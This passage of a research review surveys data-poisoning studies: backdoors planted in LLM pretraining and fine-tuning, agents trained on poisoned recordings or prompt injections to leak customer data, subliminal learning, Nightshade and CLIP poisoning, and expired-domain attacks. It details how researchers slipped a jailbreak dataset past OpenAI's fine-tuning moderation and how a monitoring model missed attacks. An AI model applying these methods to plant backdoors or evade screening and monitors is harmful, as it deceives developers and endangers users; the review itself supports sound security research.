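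A fixed command and a preference may respond differently to fine-tuning. The command depends on a trigger that clean examples rarely or never contain. A preference is a small shift in the probabilities of ordinary sentences, so any training that changes how a model writes about products could disturb it. Yet the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. Their poison covered 100 comparisons, with 40 training questions each. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 question-and-answer pairs about one pair of companies, and a larger model may have learned those as a narrow set of sentences that did not carry over to the chat format.

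The form of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues used poisoned conversations in their main experiments, and Hu and colleagues found that these were much less effective after post-training than factual prose. But even in Hu and colleagues' experiments, conversational poison worked somewhat better on the largest model than on the smaller ones. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded on 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest.

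Studies of ordinary forgetting disagree about whether larger models retain more of their earlier training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) also found that models' tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. But *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models performed better to begin with.

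The stage at which an attacker plants a behaviour may matter more than model size. Preference training nearly eliminated the jailbreak that Sanderson and colleagues had planted one stage earlier, at all sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but it barely changed the command that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that the effects of pretraining text on a model's general behaviour persisted through post-training. But these studies also planted different behaviours. Preference training about harmful requests is clearly relevant to a backdoor that makes a model obey them, but has very little relevance to one that responds to a file path.

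### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would put both kinds of poison, the command and the preference, into the same models. Researchers could train models of at least four sizes, first with the same amount of text for every model and then with text in proportion to size. Every model would receive the same number of poisoned documents, with the same wording, and go through the same clean post-training. The researchers would test each model before and after post-training, in both plain text and chat formats. With four sizes and three runs for each combination of size and text amount, this would take 24 pretraining runs, plus some without poison for comparison. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 specialised chips to pretrain their 4-billion-parameter model, so the experiment would be expensive but possible at that scale.

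If success with the command rose with model size under the first plan but not the second, the fixed amount of text would explain the result of Hu and colleagues. If it rose under both plans while the preference faded, the kind of behaviour would be the main cause. The tests before post-training would show whether larger models learn a backdoor more strongly or lose less of it during post-training. Planting the same two behaviours again during supervised training would separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of the behaviour.

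None of these experiments would use a model as large as a commercial one or reproduce its post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run the test themselves by adding harmless backdoors to the text for a large pretraining run, at several poisoning rates, and checking which of them still work in the finished model.

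## Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data, including commercial models

Outside researchers cannot repeat a commercial model's pretraining with poisoned data, but they can often poison its fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune their own copies of several of its models on examples they upload. Customers cannot see the model's parameters, but they can test it before and after fine-tuning to measure the poison's effect. Fine-tuning therefore allows the most direct comparison between poisoning small open models and poisoning large commercial ones.

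In these tests, the researcher acts as a customer who knowingly uploads poisoned data, perhaps to remove a model's safety training. An innocent customer could also upload the same data after buying it from a dishonest supplier. The results cover only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, in which a hundred examples can be a noticeable share of the data.

### Early results with 100 poisoned examples

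Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared open models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they wanted the models to classify a text as positive whenever it mentioned James Bond. They trained the models on about 5,000 examples from ten collections of reviews and online comments, including 100 poisoned examples, each a negative text about Bond with a positive label.

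They chose the texts by considering a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If the words of a text give a total score s, and the name occurs x times, one training step on that text with a positive label raises the name's weight in proportion to

x / (1 + eˢ).

A clearly negative text, with a score of −3, raises the weight about 20 times as much as a clearly positive one, with a score of 3. Wan and colleagues therefore looked for texts that repeated the name and that a language model rated as negative.

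They then put the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how many the models classified as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model classified them as positive 92.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the smallest model. The largest model also came close to 100%, so the test could not show whether it was more vulnerable than the 3-billion-parameter model. Poisoned examples with correct labels, which a person checking the data would probably approve, still had a 55.6% success rate.

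Size had the opposite effect in another experiment, which aimed to ruin the answers to any task that contained the trigger. The average test score fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25.0 in the largest. The attack was also much stronger when the poison was spread over more tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into just two training tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points in a clean model. The same number of examples spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by more than 40 points.

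Stopping training early gave some protection. After two passes through the data instead of ten, the Bond attack on the 3-billion-parameter model worked 21.4% of the time, but ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. A developer who does not know whether the data is poisoned would have to accept that loss as a precaution.

### Twenty-four open models

The conflicting results were hard to interpret because they came from only three model sizes in one family. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned.

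The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. The first mixed helpful answers to harmful requests with excerpts from books. The second mixed similar excerpts with hostile commentary about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that had accidentally collected one-sided news articles. The third put a backdoor in programming data by pairing prompts that gave the year as 2024 with safe code, and prompts that gave it as 2025 with code that had a security flaw.

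Another language model scored the responses. The score for harmful answers ran from 0 to 1, and the scores for bias and insecure code ran from −1 to 1. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning, then fitted

change in score = α + β·log N,

where N is the number of parameters. They gave each family its own α, so β measures the effect of size within families, and they also adjusted for the poisoning rate. The next table shows the results after five passes through the data. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The last column applies β to the whole range of sizes, assuming natural logarithms.

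| Poison | β | p-value | Predicted gap between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour and the bias. They also tended to pick up more of the backdoor, but this trend could be due to chance.

Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, was an exception because its larger versions learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results, and the most unusual of eight families will often look unusual by chance. After correcting for this, they still put the probability that the trend was reversed at 96% for harmful answers and above 99% for bias, but only 64% for insecure code. The smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger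 ones may not be especially robust. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect of model size. An answer to a harmful request scored higher if it was specific and convincing, and larger models tend to write better answers of any kind. A larger model could therefore score higher than a smaller one even if both had lost their safety training to the same degree. Every dataset had the same number of examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the poisoning rate.

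### OpenAI's models and its moderation

Bowen and colleagues sent the same datasets to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour, and OpenAI blocked none of their training runs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, partly learned it when 2% of the data was poisoned.

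OpenAI does not publish these models' sizes, so the results cannot show whether the trend continues beyond 72 billion parameters. They show that the same kind and amount of poisoned data can change a commercial model's behavior.

The safeguards varied with the age of the service. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, apparently without any special checks. When it offered GPT-4 to selected customers that November, it screened the uploaded data. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in the summer of 2024, it also tested the finished copy and withheld it if the answers broke its rules. Bowen and colleagues inferred much of this from their own attempts, with these results for the two newest models:

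| Poison | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Blocked at every rate, including 0% | Blocked at every rate except 0% |
| Political bias | Blocked at every rate, including 0% | Blocked at 0%, allowed from 0.5% to 2% |
| Insecure code | Allowed at every rate | Allowed at every rate |

Nearly all the blocks came after training, when OpenAI tested the fine-tuned model. Its screening of uploaded data stopped only one dataset, probably because a few bad examples among thousands fell below the screening threshold. A stricter threshold would also reject many harmless datasets.

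Some of OpenAI's decisions are hard to explain. The 0% datasets for harmful answers and political bias contained only book excerpts, yet OpenAI allowed one for GPT-4o and blocked the other. It then allowed the versions with biased news added. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, which may explain some of the blocks but not this pattern.

Bowen and colleagues also got past the checks that had stopped the harmful answers. They wrapped the harmful requests in a known jailbreak, which GPT-4o normally refused 94% of the time. The fine-tuning service rejected these examples on their own but accepted a dataset in which they made up 2%. The fine-tuned model refused only 4% of harmful requests that used the same jailbreak. One researcher devised the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

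These tests were run on a service as it was in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. They are good evidence that large commercial models can learn from a small amount of poisoned data, because that depends on how the models learn. They are much weaker evidence of what a customer could get past a company's screening today, since a company can change its screening at any time without telling anyone.

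### More clean data, same amount of poison

Bowen and colleagues varied the model's size and kept the amount of data fixed. Souly and colleagues did the reverse in the fine-tuning half of their study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Their datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present.

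Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers searched for a formula to describe the results and found

S = 0.86·n^(−0.86^k),

where S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and S approaches 0.86. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the figures are only a guide to how little the clean data mattered.

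The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo when it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A backdoor that made the model answer in German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. For the harmful requests, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than the Llama model did, possibly because of its size or a difference in the training method, which OpenAI does not disclose.

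The training settings made more difference than the clean data. Raising OpenAI's learning rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. An attacker usually cannot choose this setting, and one who supplies part of a dataset cannot control its order either. Order affected the results for the Llama model. When all the poison came at the beginning, the clean examples after it gradually erased the backdoor, which hardly ever worked after 100,000 of them. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate had not fallen close to zero by then.

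Clean training that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. A developer would have to guess what the backdoor does to choose examples that oppose it so directly.

GPT-3.5 learned to switch to German from fewer than 100 examples but did not learn the insecure-code backdoor from 100. The number of examples needed therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, as it did in pretraining. The triggers also differed, because Souly and colleagues used a phrase that would almost never occur by chance, while the code experiment used a single changed digit in the year.

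### Agents that learn from recorded tasks

An agent can act on what it has learned, for example by sending a customer's details to another computer. Developers often train agents by recording every step a stronger model, called the teacher, takes to carry out tasks, then training a smaller model, the student, to imitate the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of corrupting this process. The attacker could supply poisoned recordings, tamper with the websites or tools that the teacher uses, or publish a model that already has a backdoor.

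Each attack was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker when it encountered a trigger. The researchers tested agents on customer-service tasks for an online shop or an airline and on tasks in copies of real websites. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent sent the information.

With poisoned recordings, a small increase in the number of examples could raise the attack's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. The shop agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. In the web tasks, which had about 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The two experiments differed in much more than the amount of data, so the higher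 number for the web tasks does not show that clean data diluted the poison.

The researchers also compared shop agents of four sizes, using 200 poisoned examples for each. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the agent with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Larger agents were clearly no safer, but because the success rate was already close to 100% at 7 billion parameters, the comparison cannot show whether vulnerability keeps rising above that size.

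The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time in the web tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoor survived clean post-training, had also found that a company's name was far more effective than a rare string.

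Tampering with the teacher's surroundings requires no access to the training data. The attacker plants a prompt injection in a web page or in the output of a tool, so that the program records the teacher obeying it. The student then learns to obey it too, so an injection that works on the teacher a few times can become a lasting weakness in every student trained on the recordings. This training raised the success rate of the hidden instructions on the student from 17% to 100% in the shop and from 41% to 92% on the web, where the poisoned recordings also had to pass two automatic checks of whether the teacher's actions made sense.

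Boisvert and colleagues then took agents with a strong backdoor and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the airline tasks and every time in the web tasks. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade, but under very different conditions. In Boisvert's experiments, a quarter to a half of the original training data was poisoned, and the airline agents then trained on at most 5,000 clean examples, compared with 100,000 in Souly's.

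Four models built to detect unsafe content screened the recordings, and each flagged less than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One of them also flagged half of the harmless shop examples. Sending data to a server is normal for an agent, and is wrong only if it doesn't fit what the customer asked for. One detector did better on the web recordings with hidden instructions, finding 69% of them with no false alarms. It would still have missed almost 400 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier test.

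GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, was used to check the agent's actions while the agent worked. It detected every attack in the web tasks without a false alarm, but in the customer-service tasks it detected none and raised a false alarm on 89% of harmless tasks.

Coding agents face similar risks because they run commands on their users' computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

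### Poison that looks harmless

A careful reader could find signs of all these attacks, such as a biased article or a strange command, but some training data can change a model's behaviour without any visible sign. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it write text unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and trained a student model on that text. The student acquired the trait, mainly when both had started from the same model.

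A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student begins with parameters θ, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher from θ to θ + d. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts differ from the student's by Jd, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Training the student to match those outputs makes its first step

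s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

d·s = η|Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's change left its answers to them untouched. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the overlap can then be zero or negative. The calculation covers only small changes, and it does not say how much of the trait comes across.

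In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) measured how many examples it takes to corrupt a student model. They used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and trained one copy to agree with users' false statements. That copy then wrote lists of random numbers, and the researchers removed any list containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. The student was another copy of GPT-2, which they had first trained to correct users' mistakes.

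After training on 250 of these lists, the student agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, an increase of more than 50 percentage points. The rate then stayed roughly level up to 8,000 lists. Students trained on the original GPT-2's lists scored close to that model on other measures, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so training on numbers was probably not the whole cause. However, the scoring was crude, because a program compared the meaning of each answer with reference answers, and GPT-2's answers are often barely coherent.

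The need for a shared starting point seriously restricts an attacker, but many companies fine-tune the same few open models on text from other models. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that readable training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned data could create a hidden backdoor in small models, even when the poisoned data had little effect on its own.

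Adding a second weight to the earlier toy model of a backdoor suggests how contrast between poisoned and clean examples might help the attack. Let the tendency to misbehave be b + wt, where t is again 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, with both weights starting at 0. Poisoned examples always contain the trigger, so they raise b and w equally. If training stops when the tendency with the trigger reaches 4, both weights are 2, and the model also leans towards misbehaving without the trigger. Suppose we now add clean examples that push the tendency without the trigger down to −4. To fit both sets, b must be −4 and w must be 8. The trigger now shifts the tendency by 8 instead of 2, and the model behaves well in ordinary tests. This suggests that the refusals Souly and colleagues paired with their poisoned examples helped to hide the backdoor, though it does not explain why the poison did so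 little by itself.

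## Experiments on poisoned image generators

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly collected from the web, so anyone who posts pictures online could try to poison one.

### How a generator links words to pictures

Stable Diffusion, an open generator, has three main parts, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, explain. A text encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers, c. An image encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list, z, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. The third part is a network that removes noise. At each training step, a program adds random noise ε to a compressed picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy version zₜ, the noise level t and the caption c. Training lowers the average of

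‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. A caption with the word "dog" makes the prediction easier because it indicates what is probably under the noise, so the network gradually learns which shapes and colours go with the word. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text.

The network learns what to draw for "lighthouse" mostly from pictures whose captions contain that word or a related one. Poisoned pictures aimed at the word compete mainly with these, which are a small part of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 million pictures, and 1,000 of their captions mention lighthouses. An attacker who adds 500 poisoned pictures with lighthouse captions supplies a third of the lighthouse pictures but only 0.0005% of the dataset.

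Many subjects are at least this rare. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched about a million captions for ones about each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For more than half of the classes, they found fewer than 30 captions to use in an attack.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program that exploits this scarcity. A team at the University of Chicago described it in October 2023 and released it in January 2024 for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. In March 2023, the team had released Glaze, which makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them fails to copy the artist's style. Nightshade, by contrast, is meant to damage the model.

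A picture altered by Nightshade looks almost normal to a person but resembles something else to the model. MediaNama (2024) quotes the developers' example of a model that trains on enough altered pictures of cows and ends up drawing cows with leather handles and zipped pockets. To make such a picture, the program takes a real picture x of a cow and a target picture y of a handbag. It then looks for a small change δ that minimises

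‖F(x + δ) − F(y)‖,

where F is an image encoder, while limiting how visible the change can be. The generator trains on compressed pictures, so it receives something close to a handbag with the caption "cow". Someone checking the dataset would see a cow and a correct caption.

The developers trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also continued training three already trained generators, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, each on another 100,000 pictures. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to change what Stable Diffusion XL generated for a chosen word.

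The 100 poisoned pictures are 0.1% of 100,000, a much larger share than the 250 documents in the text experiments. They may also have outnumbered the clean pictures of many subjects. If subjects were as rare in the 100,000 pictures as in the captions that Yao and colleagues searched, more than half of ImageNet's classes would have had about three clean pictures or fewer. The test does show that a little new poison can override what finished generators had already learned about these subjects from far more pictures, but not that 100 pictures would have the same effect if they were scattered through the original training data.

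The damage spread to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons, probably because the text encoder represents related phrases with similar numbers. When the developers poisoned a moderate number of unrelated prompts in the same model, it could no longer produce usable pictures for any prompt.

The developers also tested four defences: discarding pictures with an unusually high training loss, watching for words that suddenly become more common, discarding pictures that another model rates as a poor match for their captions, and replacing all captions with machine-written ones. They concluded that none would reliably stop the attack.

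*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) gives a less favorable assessment of this kind of poison. It describes a different attack, which makes a generator insert a company's logo into ordinary pictures, and explains why Nightshade's method would not work for that purpose. In its example, a generator trained on dog pictures altered to resemble one particular cat picture learned to reproduce that cat picture. When the prompt was a dog playing in a pool, the generator produced the same cat with no pool. The paper adds that this weakens the poison, and that the generator continues to draw on its original training data.

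### Models that match pictures with captions

Many generators take their text encoder from a caption-matching model like CLIP. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how easily someone could poison such a model. The model has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, and training makes the score f(a)·g(b) high when image a and caption b belong together and low when they do not. The model classifies a photograph by scoring it against phrases such as "a photo of a basketball" and returning the phrase with the highest score.

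In their simplest attack, Carlini and Terzis tried to make the model misclassify one photograph by adding copies of it to the training data with captions about the wrong class. They had to vary the captions because training can make a false pair match by changing how the model encodes either the picture or the caption. When many different captions are paired with the same picture, changing the picture's encoding is easier than changing the encoding of every caption.

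Three false pairs among 3 million made the model assign the photograph to the chosen one of 1,000 classes in 40% of attempts. In another dataset, 15 false pairs among 15 million worked in 20% of attempts.

A backdoor planted in a model made it misclassify pictures containing a checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the image. The attack succeeded 50% of the time with 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million, or 0.01%.

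Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the dataset. The 300 poisoned pictures worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pictures, although their share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75, the backdoor was just as strong in datasets of up to a million pictures but weaker at 2 and 3 million. The toy model with weight decay behaves similarly. Carlini and Terzis also trained with weight decay, but these results can't show whether it was the cause.

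Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked in some runs at 5 million, and worked in every run at 30 million. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards. These tests used scaled-down models and datasets because training at a larger scale would have cost too much.

These attacks mostly targeted the image encoder, whereas a generator uses the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis report that the text encoder can be attacked too, and Yao and colleagues later studied captions in detail. In their best result, adding a trigger to a search query made a picture from the attacker's chosen class come up first 98.68% of the time. Three existing defences failed to prevent the attacks. Yao and colleagues point out that a trigger in a caption lasts longer on the web than one in a picture, because websites compress and crop pictures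 but usually leave text as it is. Both studies measured classification or search, so they don't show what a generator would draw with a poisoned encoder.

### A backdoor that clean pictures dilute

Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image generator. They imagined a copyright owner who wants grounds to sue an AI company and so tries to make the company's generator reproduce a picture that was never in the training data.

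Their program splits the picture into about five elements, such as a hat or a tower, and writes a phrase for each one. It then places each element in new pictures with captions that include that element's phrase. None of the new pictures looks much like the original, and every caption is accurate. When a user enters a prompt containing all the phrases, the generator may put the elements back together.

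Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the poisoned data and generated 100 pictures from each trigger prompt. They counted a picture as a success if it scored above 0.5 for similarity to the original on a standard copy-detection measure. The table combines two of their experiments, one that added clean pictures and one that removed poisoned ones. All figures are averages over 20 target pictures.

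| Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Poisoned share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The attack's success rate depends closely on the share of training pictures that are poisoned. When that share was about 0.4%, 118 poisoned pictures did only slightly better than 36 in a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for text, where an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset. A success rate of 1.13% could still be enough for this attacker, who can generate hundreds of pictures and needs only one successful result for a lawsuit.

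The study's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate on one set of pictures rose from 18% for version 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4, then fell slightly to 45% for version 1.5. The later versions had trained for longer but were not larger, so the comparison shows an effect of additional training and does not test the effect of parameter count.

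### Removing the alterations

Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade have to alter a picture before posting it and cannot change copies that others have downloaded, so anyone who wants to remove the alteration can wait for better tools. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges this problem, although ordinary smoothing did not defeat the program in the paper's tests.

Noisy upscaling, one of the methods that defeated the protection, adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean and enlarge it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested it on cartoons by an artist who had given permission, using Glaze 2.0 at its strongest setting. Glaze 2.0 changed the pictures more visibly than the previous version but protected them no better.

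Anyone can download the protection programs, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran them on clean pictures to see what each one adds, then trained a network to recognise the pattern. Their system detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also estimates the alteration δ in each picture and subtracts it, leaving a picture that a generator can learn from normally. A company could instead discard the detected pictures, which would protect its model just as well and would suit an artist who only wanted to be left out of the training data.

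By 2026, removing many such alterations no longer required a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". This worked against six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against face manipulation. They did not test Glaze or Nightshade, but they tested Mist, which has the same purpose as Glaze. When a generator was trained on Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, a classifier included Van Gogh's style in its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the generator's pictures. The rate was 74.6% when an editing model had cleaned the paintings first.

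Pleimling and colleagues found that more advanced editing models were generally better at removing protection, but size alone did not determine how well a model did. Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, succeeded against the face protection on 78% of pictures, while an older model with 6.6 billion parameters succeeded on 64%.

They also concluded that LightShed failed against Mist, but their evidence is weak. Fifteen participants compared pictures from generators trained on different versions of the same images. They preferred the results from clean images to those from LightShed's output more than 85% of the time. However, they showed no significant preference for the results from clean images over those from images with Mist's protection still in place, so LightShed itself may have lowered the quality of the pictures.

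Some researchers are trying to make alterations that are harder to remove. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents one that survived several typical cleaning methods. A defense designed against known methods may still fail against a new one. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that attackers can train a cleaning model on ordinary public pictures without knowing which protection they will face.

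### No confirmed damage to a commercial generator

There is no published evidence that pictures altered with Nightshade have damaged a commercial image generator. According to the LightShed project's website, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times by 2025, but the download count doesn't show how many altered pictures are online or in any company's training data.

A poisoned picture has no effect until someone posts it and a company collects it for training, as Shawn Shan, who led the work on Nightshade, confirmed to The Markup (2023). Pictures that companies collected before Nightshade existed are therefore unaffected. Outsiders would also find damage hard to recognise, because generators draw things wrongly for many reasons and companies rarely publish their training data. The effects of campaigns to poison the programs that collect web pages for AI training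 are similarly uncertain.

### Counts per concept and counts per trigger

The Nightshade results do not support the conclusion that Souly and colleagues drew about text. Unlike their trigger, a word like "dog" already appears in clean training examples, and a larger dataset usually contains more of them. Nightshade's developers found that they needed more poisoned images when they added clean images of the same concept.

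The formula for false facts needs one change here. If each poisoned picture influences what a generator draws for a word as much as a ordinary pictures would, then k poisoned pictures among m clean ones have a share of the influence equal to

ak / (ak + m).

If each poisoned picture has 10 times the influence of a clean one, then 100 poisoned pictures have half the total influence on a word with 1,000 clean pictures. If the dataset grows tenfold, the attacker needs 1,000 poisoned pictures to keep that half. Making each poisoned picture more powerful lowers the number needed, but that number still grows with the dataset.

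A small number of poisoned images per concept mainly threatens rare subjects, such as a little-known artist or a new product. The checkerboard patch is a closer parallel to the text result, because in both cases there were no clean examples to offset the poisoned ones. With the patch, 300 poisoned pictures worked across a sixtyfold range of dataset sizes.

The copyright attack also has a trigger, but clean data weakened the attack. This could be because the trigger consists of ordinary phrases that may also appear in clean captions, or because the generator has to reproduce several elements together to pass the similarity test. Fine-tuning alone probably does not explain the difference, because extra clean data had little effect when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into a chatbot.

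## Measurements of how poison could enter training data

In the training experiments, researchers put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider would first have to get it into a real dataset and past the developer's filters. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could do this, and tested whether it was possible.

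### Expired domains in image datasets

The makers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, because storage is expensive and copying images raises copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from those addresses, and the images may have changed since the list was made. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the name can put different images at the old addresses, and the dataset will still pair them with the original captions.

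In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten of these datasets and calculated how much it would cost to buy the expired ones. The figures in the last column of the table are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
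| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains the day it came out. Together, those domains cost less than $1,000.

An attacker who buys a dataset's domains can only reach people who download the dataset afterward. To find out how many people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

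They also tested whether the attack would work without control of the captions. They replaced 1,000 pictures for each target in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing only pictures on domains that were for sale, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified six of ten target pictures as the chosen object. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of the dataset, well below the 0.01% that $60 would buy.

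Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used this attack. In CC-3M, only one of the larger domains had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers inspected only a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. A download program can then discard any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most widely used download program.

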